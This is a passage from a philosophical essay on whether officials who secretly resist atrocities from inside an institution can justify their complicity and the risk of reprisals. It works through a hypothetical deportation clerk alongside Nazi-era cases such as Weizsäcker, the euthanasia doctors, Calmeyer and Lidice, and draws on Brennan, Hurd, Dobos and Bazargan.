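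In the book that followed, Braun compared two neighboring towns with similar populations. Carter-Chand (2021), in *Review of Robert Braun, Protectors of Pluralism*, reports that 42% of Jews survived in Almelo, where the local Catholic church helped them, and 22% escaped deportation in Borne, where the Catholic churches did not. This gap may not reflect a difference in the risk of discovery, because survival also depended on finding a hiding place. If two-thirds of those who hid stayed hidden in both towns, then 63% of Jews would have hidden in Almelo and 33% in Borne, and the whole gap would come from how many people found a place to hide.

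Braun's theory covers both willingness to help and the capacity to do it safely, and survival figures alone can't separate the two. Carter-Chand also stresses the theory's limits. Isolation seems to matter as much as minority status. In a mostly Catholic part of Belgium, a Catholic chaplain ran a successful rescue with the help of remote farmers. Most Christian minorities in Germany aligned themselves with the Nazi state. The theory applies less well where rescuers acted individually, as in Poland, so it offers little guidance about a clerk who acts alone.

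Discovery could also undo years of protecting a hidden family, even on the last day of the occupation. The protection became permanent only with liberation, and nobody knew when that would come. When the odds turned against the helpers after 19 months, they could not stop without putting the family on the street.

### What earlier repression taught

The clerk's calculation also leaves out learning. Finkel (2015), in *The Phoenix Effect of State Repression*, argues that resistance lasts longer among people who have already lived through selective repression, which targets particular people or groups rather than a whole population. Some of them learn to organize under surveillance and still have those skills when much worse repression begins.

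Finkel compared Jewish resistance in three ghettos. In Kraków, the Zionist underground wanted to rise against the Germans but was weak and unskilled, and never managed it. In Białystok, Zionists who had gained underground experience during the Soviet occupation of 1939–41 rebelled and persuaded the communists to join them. In Minsk, communists concentrated on getting people out to the forests.

To see whether the pattern held more widely, Finkel collected data on just over 1,000 ghettos. Uprisings took place in 23 of the 317 ghettos in eastern Poland, which the Soviets had occupied before the Germans did. They took place in 4 of the 360 ghettos in the rest of Poland and 3 of the 328 within the Soviet Union's pre-1939 borders. The rate was about 7% in eastern Poland and 1% in each of the other regions, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

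The regression is less conclusive. Among the 339 Polish ghettos with complete data, a location in eastern Poland was associated with 4.4 times the odds of an uprising, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.95 to 20.8, which narrowly includes 1, or no effect. The size of a town's Zionist membership predicted uprisings more clearly, while the size of the ghetto and whether it had a wall or fence did not. Finkel calls the analysis a plausibility test because the data don't measure skill directly.

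Even the clear regional difference provides only a little evidence about discovery. Finkel counted uprisings because secret groups left so few records. An uprising shows that some group stayed hidden until it was ready to fight. A ghetto without one might have had a group that the Germans destroyed early, a group that chose escape over fighting, or no group at all.

Besides teaching resisters to be careful, selective repression removes the people who are easiest to catch, so those who remain may have been more careful from the start. Whether they learned caution or began with it, the risk would be higher for beginners than for those who have lasted. The registry clerk is a beginner learning on the job, so the risk would be highest in the first months, before the clerk has achieved much.

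### Why the estimates lean

Suppose 100 clerks in different registries run the same scheme for a year, each with a 5% risk of discovery per month. On average, the authorities catch 46 of them, and the other 54 escape discovery. One historian, working from court files, finds all 46 failures and 6 successful clerks who later wrote memoirs, and concludes that the authorities caught 88%. Another, working from awards to celebrated rescuers, finds 30 of the successes and 5 of the failures, and concludes that they caught 14%. Both historians count their cases correctly, but their sources leave out so many of the other clerks that neither figure is close to the actual 46%.

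The first historian's sources leave out undiscovered successes, while the second's leave out failures. Failed rescues are particularly likely to be missing, because the people who could have described them were often killed. Braun's study is stronger than most on this point because it combined wartime registration lists with books commemorating the dead. Its data therefore include Jews whom nobody rescued as well as those with a rescuer to honor.

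Some failures are never recorded in any source. A clerk may alter 40 files that the deportation office never consults, retire, and tell nobody. No auditor discovers the scheme, so anyone who measures success by staying hidden will count it as a success. Partial failures are even easier to miss. Suppose a year of durable alterations ends with 35 people on the list still in the country. If each had a 40% chance of avoiding deportation anyway, the alterations saved about 21 of them on average. The clerk sees all 35 and cannot tell which of them needed help.

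Clerks are also poor judges of their own plans, because they have strong reasons to want the risk of discovery to be low. Months without any sign of discovery are some evidence that it is. Suppose a clerk first thinks the monthly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, which averages 5%. After 12 quiet months, 1% is the more likely figure by nearly three to one, and the average falls to about 3%. But this reasoning holds only if the clerk would have noticed a discovery. An investigator who has found the alterations may show no sign of it while waiting to see who else is involved.

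How much an error in the estimated risk matters depends again on what discovery would undo. Suppose the clerk knows only that the monthly risk of discovery is between 2% and 10%. If the benefits are durable, the expected number of rescues over two years is between 33 and 75, and the scheme does substantial good at either end of that range. If the benefits are reversible, the expected number is between 8 and 59. The clerk then can't justify two years of risk to colleagues by citing the 59, and would need either better evidence about the risk or a much earlier stopping date.

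## Taking part in wrongdoing in order to resist it later

While the clerk stays hidden, they continue their ordinary work on deportations. Many people who resist from inside an institution keep its trust this way, carrying out some of the wrong now in the hope of preventing more of it, often much later.

The harm is usually more certain than the benefit. Suppose a clerk stops altering files for a year to win promotion to the post that controls the master index, planning to destroy the index once promoted. During that year, the clerk's hard work leads to 30 deportations that a slower worker would not have completed. The plan works only if the clerk wins the promotion, the office makes no second copy of the index, and nobody stops the clerk from destroying it. If each of these has an even chance, the plan has a 12.5% chance of success. If success would save 300 people, the plan saves 37.5 on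 average, slightly more than the 30 deported. But if harming someone counts three times as heavily as failing to save someone, the plan needs a 30% chance of success (3 × 30/300), well above the 12.5% it has.

### The State Secretary

Ernst von Weizsäcker was State Secretary, the second-highest official in the German Foreign Office, from 1938 until the spring of 1943. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him with other senior officials in the Ministries Case. He conceded that he had looked like a willing collaborator. According to the tribunal's *Judgment* of April 1949, his defense was that he had secretly belonged to the resistance, tried to sabotage the policies he appeared to support, and joined in plans for the army to remove Hitler.

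The judges were suspicious, because even the guiltiest defendant can claim to have meant "no" when he said "yes". They would accept such a defense only if other evidence fully corroborated it, though they recognized that someone plotting against a dictator could not leave obvious evidence. Weizsäcker had some corroboration. Lord Halifax, Britain's Foreign Secretary from 1938 to 1940, swore that his advisers had often told him that Weizsäcker was a convinced opponent of Nazi policy who used his post to hinder it. The Bishop of Chichester swore that Weizsäcker had encouraged peace efforts at great risk to himself.

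The most important charge concerned France. In March 1942 Adolf Eichmann of the SS asked whether the Foreign Office objected to deporting 1,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz, and two days later the SS asked to add 5,000 more. The Foreign Office replied that it had no objection, and Weizsäcker initialed the reply. He told the tribunal that these people were already interned and in danger, so deportation might have seemed safer. He also said that the name Auschwitz meant nothing to anyone then. The judges thought he was guilty even if he didn't know that Auschwitz was a death camp, because he knew what the SS had done to Jews elsewhere.

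Weizsäcker said he stayed in office because he could hold the opposition together, by passing on information and keeping its members in useful posts, and because he might be able to help negotiate peace. The judges believed him but counted his reasons only in mitigation. They held that nobody may consent to murder in the hope of eventually ridding society of the chief murderer. They called such consent "a crime of imminent actuality" and the later benefit "but a future hope".

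Despite this contrast, a more definite plan with a firm date for the coup would probably not have helped Weizsäcker, because the judges also rejected the general claim that people may commit serious crimes in the hope of preventing others. One of his own witnesses agreed. Fabian von Schlabrendorff, who took part in the plot of July 20, 1944, against Hitler, testified that belonging to the resistance did not justify anyone in becoming a party to the murder of Jews.

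It is also unclear that Weizsäcker had to consent in order to keep his post. The Foreign Office was supposed to advise on international law. He could have pointed out that the deportations violated the Hague Convention, or warned that they would cause outrage abroad, without revealing what he thought of Hitler. The judges accepted that his superiors would have removed an official who objected constantly, but a single legal warning would have been much less risky.

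Weizsäcker asked Military Tribunal IV to reconsider its judgment, and the defense argued that his consent to the deportations made no difference because others had already decided on them. In *United States v Weizsaecker* (1949), an order issued that December, the judges called it "idle to speculate" whether anyone would have followed contrary advice. If he had given an honest warning and the SS had ignored it, he would have been innocent. So a refusal needed no chance of success, which makes sense because refusing harms nobody. The judges upheld his conviction for the deportations. By two votes to one, they set aside his other conviction, for aggression against Czechoslovakia, and cut his sentence from seven years to five.

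Weizsäcker's claims of sabotage also show how obstruction from inside can turn into help. He suggested that his legal department had tried to delay the deportation of Jews from countries allied with Germany. In December 1941 its lawyers had advised that a joint treaty with all these countries would be hard to achieve and had recommended separate agreements, which Germany then made. The judges could not see how this advice had obstructed anything.

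### The doctors' lists

During the Second World War, the Nazi state killed large numbers of psychiatric and disabled patients in a program it called euthanasia. The program relied on doctors and officials to select patients and pass on their names. After the war, some of them said they had listed some patients to save others, and that a more willing colleague would otherwise have listed everyone.

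Unlike Weizsäcker, they claimed to have rescued people while taking part in the killing. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients, lists 80 to be killed and leaves off 20. If a replacement would certainly have listed all 100, then nobody dies because the doctor stayed, and 20 people live. But suppose a careless replacement would have left off ten patients at random. The doctor still saves ten more people than the replacement would have, but about eight of the 80 on the doctor's list would have lived if the doctor had resigned. Those eight have a complaint even though fewer people died overall.

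In 1946 a Berlin court convicted Hilde Wernicke, a doctor who had given nurses the names of patients to kill, and the authorities executed her. As Bryant (2005) recounts in *Confronting the “Good Death”*, courts in West Germany later became far more lenient. In 1949, for example, a court in Münster acquitted three doctors who had taken part in the killing of about 1,000 people but had kept some patients off the lists. The court accepted a defense of "extra-statutory necessity", which judges had developed for emergencies the criminal code did not cover.

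The Supreme Court for the British Zone, the highest court in British-occupied Germany, rejected this reasoning. *Der Prozeß der weiteren Rehabilitierung und offenen Wiedereingliederung der Kriegsverbrecher* (1955), a hostile article in an East German law journal, describes the ruling. The judges held that human lives are of equal value in law, so the doctors could not justify the deaths of some patients by the survival of others. However, the judges allowed a doctor to be personally exempted from punishment, although the act remained unlawful. This was possible only if the trial court first established that the doctor disapproved of the killings and took part only to prevent, disrupt and limit them as far as possible.

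According to the journal, this test concerns motive and effort and sets no minimum number of survivors. The names of patients a doctor left off a list would be evidence of both, but only if the program would otherwise have taken those patients. A doctor who spared patients because they were useful farm workers could also provide such names.

In the best-known of these trials, a Düsseldorf court acquitted Walter Creutz, a medical officer in the Rhineland's provincial administration. It found that he had done his best to sabotage the program and had saved up to 3,000 patients. According to the blog Holocaust Controversies (2010), the Supreme Court for the British Zone overturned the acquittals of Creutz and four other defendants, but it could only send the case back for retrial, and the German court acquitted them again. For decades Creutz had a reputation as one of the few psychiatrists who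 had actively opposed the killings. *Walter Creutz and "euthanasia" in the Rhein Province* (Schmuhl, 2013) places him between resistance and collaboration.

The case of Alfred Leu is harder to defend. He was accused of murdering hundreds of adults and 70 children at a hospital near Schwerin in 1941. Witnesses described lethal injections on his wards, and others testified that during the war he had called himself a confirmed supporter of killing the mentally ill. In December 1953 a Cologne court acquitted him, finding that he had taken part only to oppose the program from within. The same court described the children as "completely below the zero line", which contradicts the Supreme Court's view that all lives have equal value.

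Bryant argues that these acquittals owed much to West Germans' impatience with war-crimes trials and their growing demands for an amnesty. West German courts convicted 809 Nazi defendants in 1950 but only 21 in 1955. Bryant thinks that by the late 1940s judges presumed euthanasia defendants innocent despite extensive evidence against them. The acquittals are therefore weak evidence that the doctors saved as many people as they claimed. The Nuremberg judges convicted Weizsäcker even though they believed his account of his motives, while the Cologne judges acquitted a man whose own reported words contradicted his defense.

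### Calmeyer's small vessel

Hans Calmeyer was a German lawyer who worked for the occupation authorities in The Hague, where he decided whether people with disputed ancestry counted as Jews. According to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, he proposed that people in the Netherlands, unlike those in Germany, be allowed to try to prove that they were not of Jewish descent even if they had belonged to a Jewish community. His superiors agreed, without realising that this created a loophole.

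Petitions soon began to arrive, often with forged papers. According to the Nationaal Onderduikmuseum, a museum about people who went into hiding, the historian Loe de Jong thought that Calmeyer knew about many of the forgeries and kept accepting them even as his conflicts with other German agencies grew. Calmeyer also rejected many petitions. The museum and Yad Vashem give different totals, and Hans Knoop, a Dutch journalist and critic of Calmeyer, gives lower ones in NL Times' *Dutch petition against German museum named for controversial WWII figure* (2020).

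| Source | Petitions | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yad Vashem | 4,787 | 2,899 | 1,868 |
| Nationaal Onderduikmuseum | 5,667 | 3,709 | Nearly 2,000 |
| Knoop, in NL Times | No total given | About 2,500 | About 1,500 |

On all three counts, Calmeyer approved between 60% and 66% of the petitions he decided. In a doctoral thesis cited by JTA, a Jewish news agency, the historian Petra van den Boomgaard similarly found that he approved about two-thirds of more than 5,000 petitions. He probably protected more people than he approved, because the descendants of people he cleared were exempt too. But rejection could easily mean death, since 96% of the Jews deported from the Netherlands were killed.

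In *Hans Calmeyer (1903-1972)*, Satink (2018) reports that historians in Germany regard Calmeyer as greater than Oskar Schindler, the factory owner who saved about 1,200 Jews. Dutch historians also judged him favorably at first, but some people later called him a *Schreibtischmörder*, a murderer who kills from behind a desk. When his home city of Osnabrück planned a museum about him, more than 200 people, including a Dutch chief rabbi, signed a protest.

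Knoop argues that Calmeyer only did official work, never broke the rules and was never in danger. If de Jong is right about the forgeries, Calmeyer did break the rules. Whether he was in danger affects how much admiration he deserves, not whether his approvals saved people. Laureen Nussbaum, who survived because Calmeyer classified her mother as "Aryan", thinks the world knows too little about him. The family of Femma Fleijsman-Swaalep, whom the Germans took from her home and school in her early teens, asked for the museum to include victims' voices, as DW reported.

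The main question is whether Calmeyer had to reject so many people to protect the rest. An official who approved every petition would soon have attracted attention, so he probably had to reject some petitions to keep approving others. But if he could safely have approved another 100, those 100 rejections protected nobody. The totals aren't enough to answer the question, because they don't show how close he was to losing his position.

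Calmeyer thought he was near the limit. A group of Portuguese Jews submitted a collective petition to exempt 4,304 people, and several anthropologists supported it by arguing that these people were not Jewish by descent. Calmeyer replied that he had "only a small vessel that would surely sink" with so many passengers. Suppose approving the petition would either have saved the whole group or led to the reversal of all 2,899 approvals in Yad Vashem's count. Approval would then have saved more people on average than refusal if its chance of holding was above about 40%. Calmeyer may have been right that the chance was lower. Even at 50%, though, the people he had already cleared could have objected to his risking their lives.

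### Judging a decision to stay

A resister who stays in office in order to act later should be able to say what that act is, when it will happen and who else has to cooperate. Weizsäcker's hopes depended on generals who might stage a coup and on foreign governments that might agree to talk, whereas Calmeyer could approve a petition himself on the day it reached his desk. The vaguer the plan, the easier it is to postpone, and each postponement means more participation in the wrongdoing. A clerk who is waiting for the right moment to destroy the index, for example, may keep deciding that next year would be better.

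It also helps if the resister can name people who are already safe. Names are better evidence than a total because others can check whether those people were really in danger and whether the resister's act protected them. The figure given for Creutz, "up to 3,000", is a maximum, and the true number could be much lower. But even well-documented rescues don't justify later wrongs. They matter to the decision to continue only as evidence that the method works. If the clerk has saved 40 people but another month of work would save nobody, the 40 are no reason to spend that month preparing deportations.

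Resisters often add that someone worse would have taken their place. Franz Schlegelberger, a senior official in the Nazi Ministry of Justice, told another Nuremberg tribunal that he had served reluctantly and had feared that a worse man would replace him, according to Famous Trials. The judges conceded that there was much truth in this but convicted him anyway.

The claim that a replacement would be worse is sometimes true, but it needs evidence about the likely successor. Calmeyer's supporters have unusually good evidence, because he had proposed the loophole himself and a stricter official might have closed it. Most officials follow the same procedure their successors would. The claim is also weaker when many people make it at once. If ten clerks each stayed for this reason, the office would keep ten experienced workers. If all ten left in the same week, deportations might stop for a month.

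Resigning can therefore do more than keep the clerk from taking part in wrongdoing. Suppose the registry needs two months to train a new clerk, and 20 people permanently escape deportation because of the backlog. At the 5% monthly risk of discovery assumed earlier, the clerk would have to keep altering files for about six months to save as many people, even if the benefits lasted. After that, staying would save more. Resigning with a public explanation might achieve even more than resigning quietly, or the registry might quickly replace the clerk and change nothing else. The Nuremberg judges found that Weizsäcker had not acted under coercion or duress and could have left his position, so staying was a choice he had to justify.

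Besides resigning, the clerk could work slowly, take sick leave before a large group of removals, or raise a legal objection of the kind Weizsäcker never made. If the clerk could keep the job while processing 150 files a month but instead processes 200, protecting the scheme does not justify processing the other 50.

### Whether any number is enough

Many people will reject this way of reasoning when the wrong is killing. They hold that no number of rescues can justify taking part in murder, because a doctor may not select one patient for death in order to save someone else. The Supreme Court for the British Zone took a similar view when it refused to weigh lives against each other. Another argument for an absolute rule is practical. Murderers can easily claim afterwards that they were secretly limiting the killing, and the postwar trials suggest that courts cannot reliably tell whether this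 is true.

The reply is that leaving also harms people. If Calmeyer had resigned to keep his conscience clear, a stricter official might have rejected Nussbaum's mother. She could have complained that he valued his own innocence above her life. A rule against taking part keeps the resister from doing wrong but does not help people who will die unless somebody with access to the files stays.

This reply is strong when a resister can save only some people and leaves the others no worse off. German policy would have sent the people Calmeyer rejected to their deaths even if he had never opened a petition. The reply is much weaker when the resister's own act contributes to the killing. Weizsäcker's consent removed a possible obstacle to 6,000 deportations, and the evidence against Leu indicated that he had personally taken part in the murders. Few people would accept that a doctor may give a child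 a lethal injection in order to stay in charge of a ward, even if the doctor later saves two other children there.

The distinction is not always clear. Calmeyer's rejections also made a murderous policy look like a fair legal process, which may have persuaded some people to wait for a decision instead of hiding. A doctor might similarly say that the patients on the list were going to die anyway. But the killers used the doctor's list to decide whom to take, whereas the petitioners Calmeyer rejected were already on a list made by someone else.

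Even if taking part in killing is always wrong, courts and other people can still treat a sincere resister more leniently than an enthusiastic killer. The Nuremberg judges did this by counting Weizsäcker's motives in mitigation, and the Supreme Court for the British Zone by allowing an exemption from punishment. Both approaches recognise that the victims were wronged, whereas ruling that the doctors had acted lawfully would deny it.

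The clerk's office deports people instead of killing them, so there is more room to weigh the good against the harm. Nobody could alter every file, and failing to alter one leaves that person in the same danger as before. But preparing the papers for a removal helps to bring it about, and this is the work that still needs a justification. The clerk might therefore do better to transfer to the records room, where he or she might be able to alter only three files a month but would not have to prepare any removals.

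## Whether retaliation counts against the resister

Moving to the records room would end the clerk's part in the removals, but it would not protect other people from what the office might do if it discovered the altered files. Besides restoring the entries, the office might retaliate, for example by deporting 60 people whose permits it would otherwise have renewed, as a warning to the registry's staff.

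The clerk could fairly reply that the officials chose to deport those 60 people and are to blame for it. Who chose the deportations may matter if they are a harm to weigh against the rescues. But retaliation can also mean that the scheme failed to achieve its aim, regardless of who is to blame.

### When retaliation defeats the aim

Suppose the clerk takes two brothers off the list, and the office finds out and deports them and their parents, whose papers were in order. The clerk was trying to protect this family and has left it worse off. The retaliation counts against the plan even though the officials acted wrongly, because the plan was meant to protect people from unjust officials.

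The same can happen to a whole community. The clerk's scheme to reduce deportations of its members fails if it saves 48 of them in a year but the office deports 60 others in retaliation. The clerk may say, perhaps truthfully, that the aim was only ever to save the 48, but the 60 deportations must then count among the scheme's harms.

Each loss should be counted only once in the formula *pG* > *wH*. If the office deports a rescued person after all, the benefit of that rescue is lost, which reduces *pG*. Harm to someone the office would have left alone if the clerk had done nothing belongs in *H*. The distinction matters because only *H* is multiplied by the weight *w*.

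Victims of retaliation also differ in what they stood to gain. The philosopher Ned Dobos contrasts two cases. In one, a rebellion provokes a government into reprisals against the persecuted group that the rebels represent. Members of this group would benefit from the rebels' victory and might accept the risk for that reason. In the other, a rebellion frightens a dictator abroad into purging his own citizens, who would gain nothing from the rebellion.

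Most victims of retaliation for the clerk's scheme would resemble the foreigners, even if they lived next door to people the clerk had saved. A successful rebellion can free a whole group, but the clerk helps only the people whose files he or she alters. The people with the most to gain are already on the lists and have little left to lose, while a neighbor with a valid permit gets no benefit from the scheme and could be badly harmed by the retaliation.

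### The fallout objection

The remaining question is how heavily the clerk must weigh harm to people like that neighbor. Brennan's *When All Else Fails* (2019) defends a broad right to resist officials who act unjustly, including by lying to them and sabotaging their work. He thinks people may resist officials under the same conditions in which they may resist private wrongdoers. He considers what he calls the fallout objection, which holds that resistance is wrong because officials are likely to retaliate by harming other innocent people or restricting their rights.

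Brennan replies that the Mafia retaliates too, so the objection gives officials no special protection. He also doubts that a threat of retaliation makes resistance wrong. In one of his examples, a police officer is shooting at children, and a bystander, Ann, is about to stop him. The officer shouts that if she shoots him, his colleagues will kill other children. In another, a woman is fighting off a rapist when his friend threatens to rape and murder three more women unless she submits. If such threats removed the right to resist, any wrongdoer could forbid resistance by making a credible threat.

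Brennan distinguishes two principles that would give threats some force:

- The strong moral extortion principle forbids defending oneself or others whenever there is a serious and credible threat that someone will respond with harm even slightly worse than the harm prevented.
- The weak moral extortion principle permits defense even when the response would be significantly worse, but requires people to back down once the threatened harm is severe enough.

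Brennan finds the weak principle more plausible because the strong one would undermine far more than self-defense. Under the strong principle, a Black man and a white woman would lose the right to live together if they knew that racists elsewhere would riot and hurt people in response.

This is a convincing argument against the strong principle, but the weak principle gives the clerk little guidance because it doesn't say where the limit is. Brennan's own limit seems high. He imagines assassinating an American president who is about to launch a nuclear attack on the Pacific island country of Tuvalu, knowing that riots will follow. In his earlier blog post *The Fall-Out Objection* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016), the rioters kill 10,000 innocent people, by his count more than the population of Tuvalu. In the book they only injure that many. In both versions he says it isn't obvious that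 the riots make the assassination wrong.

### Hurd and the shrinking of rights

Brennan takes much of his reasoning from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd. In *Is It Wrong to Do Right When Others Do Wrong?*, Hurd (2002) criticizes American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Many of its rules assume that people must act to reduce the harm from other people's foreseeable wrongdoing, and may be negligent if they don't. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Hurd objects that on this view "the perpetration of a wrong trumps the exercise of a right", so that a person has fewer rights because someone else is prepared to behave badly.

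Brennan thinks this may be slightly overstated. Perhaps the wrongdoers' potential victims, rather than the wrongdoers themselves, have a right that others hold back. He mentions the correction in passing, but it matters a good deal for the clerk. It would be perverse for the deportation office to have a claim that the clerk stop altering files, but much less perverse for the neighbor with the valid permit to tell the clerk, "You knew what they would do to us."

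Hurd and Brennan both accept that other people's wrongdoing sometimes changes what one may do. A shop assistant should not sell a baseball bat to a man who has just announced that he will beat his wife with it. A driver must steer around a drunk who has passed out in the road, although the drunk should not be there. A railway should warn a passenger before leaving her in a dangerous area. In each case, taking the wrongdoing into account is only a small burden.

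The clerk would also lose nothing by stopping, and would even be safer, but four people a month would lose their homes. The exceptions cover the clerk if they depend on what the person acting would lose, but not if they depend on what everyone who relies on the act would lose. The second reading seems better, because if Ann walked away from the children, nobody would call the loss small on the grounds that she herself was in no danger.

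Brennan wrote his blog post in July 2016, just after attackers had killed several police officers at a protest in Dallas. He argued that retaliation counts more heavily against violence used as a strategy than against defense from an immediate threat. In his view, people who wage a campaign should use violence only if it is likely to make things better, but a woman facing a rapist need not work out how his friends will react.

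Each file the clerk alters protects a particular person from removal on a particular date, which looks like defense of others. But the decision to alter four files a month for two years looks more like a campaign, and by Brennan's standard the clerk should expect the campaign to do more good than harm after counting the retaliation.

In a review of Brennan's *When All Else Fails* that shares the book's title, Sepe worries that examples about individuals leave out the institutional setting. The worry is reasonable here because nobody can be sure that the rapist's friend will keep his promise, whereas if the office has answered each of the last five forgeries with mass removals, the clerk can predict fairly well how it will respond to a sixth.

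### Threats addressed to nobody

Hostage-takers and armies that use human shields exploit other people's reluctance to cause harm. *Moral Coercion* treats both practices as using our commitment to morality for wrongful ends and defends the intuition that giving in allows evil to succeed. Giving in can also teach the wrongdoer that threats work.

No one has threatened the clerk personally, because no one knows that the clerk is altering files. If the clerk quietly stops, the office will not notice the change. So the clerk has less reason to worry about encouraging more threats than a government negotiating over hostages does. The exception is when an authority announces reprisals in advance to deter resisters it has not identified. If enough clerks comply, forgery will become rarer, and the authority may conclude that the announcement worked.

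Secrecy also prevents the clerk from deterring retaliation. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Retaliation and Extortion*, an earlier draft of Brennan's argument, cites the historians Charles Cobb and Akinyele Omowale Umoja on armed self-defense in the American civil rights movement. On their account, white attackers turned to less violent forms of oppression after learning that Black communities would shoot back, so the deterrence depended on the attackers knowing about the resistance. Cobb also reports that the movement's leaders carefully weighed the danger of retaliation before deciding where and when to use force. This is some evidence that even people with an undoubted right to defend themselves should take retaliation into account.

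Brennan expects democracies to retaliate less than dictatorships. None of the assassinations of four American presidents and thirteen members of Congress led to a terror purge, whereas the Soviet government responded to Fanni Kaplan's attempt on Lenin's life in 1918 with the Red Terror. It follows, oddly, that the fallout objection is stronger against resisting tyrants than against resisting elected officials. Brennan says he found no research on whether the pattern holds for other forms of defensive action. It may not hold in the clerk's case. Brennan thinks democracies hold back because they care about their citizens' welfare, and people facing deportation may not be citizens.

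### Rebels and rescuers

Dobos makes the most sympathetic case for disregarding retaliation. He imagines people whose government is about to murder, torture or enslave them. They could overthrow it quickly and with few casualties, but their rebellion would lead a foreign dictator to kill more of his own citizens than the rebellion would save. Dobos thinks the victims are still permitted to rebel, because morality cannot require them to go passively to their deaths on account of how somebody else will react. He also thinks they have more than an excuse, since a mere excuse would imply that they had no right to defend themselves.

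He presents this as a widely shared intuition and offers no argument for it. The intuition is strong, but someone who thinks first of the dictator's victims may not share it.

The clerk is not one of the people facing deportation, so Dobos's discussion of outsiders is more relevant. Dobos asks whether a state that intervenes to rescue foreigners must count harms that the rebels could ignore. One reason to think so is that the rebels would suffer terribly if they did nothing, while the state would lose little by staying out. Dobos answers that if a man may defend his own life even though his attacker will respond by killing bystanders, he may also hire a bodyguard or accept a stranger's help. In both cases the helper is only exercising the victim's right on his behalf.

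A police officer might be different, having accepted a duty to protect all law-abiding people equally, and so arguably may not save one of them if doing so would get several others killed. Dobos doubts that states have made that commitment to the world at large. He concludes that nobody has yet given a good general reason for holding rescuers to a stricter standard than rebels, though there may be a good reason in particular cases.

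The clerk doesn't fit the bodyguard's role well. The bodyguard's client asked for help, but most of the people whose files the clerk alters don't know that the clerk exists. One of them might have refused help on learning that 60 neighbors could face retaliation for it. The clerk also resembles the police officer to some extent, because a registry official is supposed to treat everyone on the register impartially. And the clerk decides for many people at once. On Uniacke's account of the success condition, this carries a responsibility that people defending only themselves do not have. So the rebels' exemption probably does not extend to the clerk in full.

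### Three ways of counting mediated harm

Retaliation is a mediated harm, meaning that it follows from the resister's act only through another person's free choice. Under the causal rule that helped the clerk's necessity defense, officials who knowingly retaliate would break the causal chain, while deceived officers would not. The clerk could therefore claim credit for every rescue and disclaim all the retaliation, which is suspiciously convenient. The legal rule about free and informed acts determines whom to hold criminally responsible for a result, not what someone should consider before acting.

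Bazargan (2012), in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, sets out three views of how mediated harms affect proportionality. He discusses them in the context of war, particularly the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which foreseeably sparked an insurgency that killed thousands of Iraqi civilians.

On the permissive view, mediated harms do not count. Bazargan objects that this would allow someone to trigger millions of deaths for any just aim, however small. It would also sometimes require the more harmful means. Suppose someone can save ten people either by killing one innocent person or by provoking somebody else to kill a million. Because the million deaths do not count, the permissive view requires the second method. A clerk would likewise have to choose a forgery sure to provoke 60 deportations over a safer method that cost one colleague a small fine.

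The restrictive view, which Bazargan attributes to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, does not discount a harm because someone else chose it. The clerk would have to count the 60 deportations as though a careless alteration had put those people on the list. The officials would also remain fully responsible, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them and the clerk. Bazargan finds this view too demanding, because even the Allies' war against Nazi Germany might be unjust if they had to count in full everything Germany did in response.

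The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds the intermediate view that mediated harms count at a discount. Bazargan has some sympathy with this but argues that the discount disappears when someone has a special obligation to prevent the harm. In his example, the police could save lives by freeing a captured murderer who would probably hunt down a far more prolific one. They are not permitted to do so, because they have a duty to prevent murders and would be helping to bring some about. An occupying army takes on a similar duty to the civilians it controls, and a promise or a friendship can create one too.

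The intermediate view, with Bazargan's exception, seems the most plausible of the three for the clerk. The discount applies to most of the people the office might deport in retaliation, because they are strangers to the clerk. If the clerk has told one family that their permits are safe, the discount does not apply to that family. The clerk's position as an official is harder to assess. Unlike the police, a registry clerk has no general duty to protect the public, but people with valid permits rely on the registry to keep their records in order.

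In a later article, *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) imagines a worker who negligently leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal takes it for a ride and damages property. The vandal wrongs both the property's owners and the worker, who may now have to compensate them. The article is about conduct that is wrong only because somebody might exploit it, so it applies to the clerk only if the scheme was too risky to begin with. In that case, the officials who retaliate wrong the clerk as well as the people they deport. This gives the clerk a complaint against the officials, but it doesn't answer the neighbor's complaint against the clerk.

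### Lidice

On May 27, 1942, two Czechoslovak parachutists trained in Britain attacked Reinhard Heydrich, the SS general who ruled the occupied Czech lands, as his car passed through Prague. He died on June 4. On June 10 German police surrounded Lidice, northwest of the city, though the village had taken no part in the attack. They shot 173 men and boys that day, sent the women to concentration camps, and took away the children, most of whom they later murdered. In all, the Germans killed 340 people from Lidice: 192 men, 60 women and 88 children.

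Some members of the Czech underground had foreseen reprisals and asked the exiled government in London to call off the attack because it would endanger thousands of people. The villagers of Lidice stood to gain from Germany's defeat, so they resemble the first of Dobos's two groups more than the second. But that does not mean they agreed to this operation, and the people best placed to speak for those at risk had objected to it.

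By Brennan's standard, the planners should have weighed the reprisals because the attack was part of a campaign. Its gains are harder to measure. The attack killed one of the main organizers of the genocide of Europe's Jews, though the genocide continued. It also strengthened the exiled government's standing, and in August 1942 Britain renounced the Munich Agreement of 1938, which had given part of Czechoslovakia to Germany. Reasonable people still disagree about whether these gains justified the risk, but few would say the 340 deaths were irrelevant because the Germans chose to cause them.

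Lidice also shows that a resister's secrecy can endanger others. The Germans did not find the parachutists until June 18, eight days after they destroyed the village. An authority that can't identify a resister may punish whoever it can find, and keeping the number of accomplices small does not prevent this. If the deportation office discovers the alterations but not who made them, it might threaten the whole registry. The clerk could then end the threat by confessing, at least if the office wanted the culprit more than a pretext for punishing the registry. A clerk who is prepared to confess exposes others to less risk than one who means to stay hidden whatever happens to them.

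### The Harvest Festival massacre and the baseline

Jewish fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto rose up in the spring of 1943 and held out for weeks. Prisoners revolted at Treblinka on August 2, fighters in the Białystok ghetto revolted two weeks later, and on October 14 about 300 prisoners broke out of the Sobibor death camp. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, feared more revolts and ordered the killing of the remaining Jewish forced laborers in the Lublin district of occupied Poland. On November 3 and 4, in an operation code-named "Harvest Festival", SS men and police shot about 42,000 people, most of them at the Majdanek, Trawniki and Poniatowa camps.

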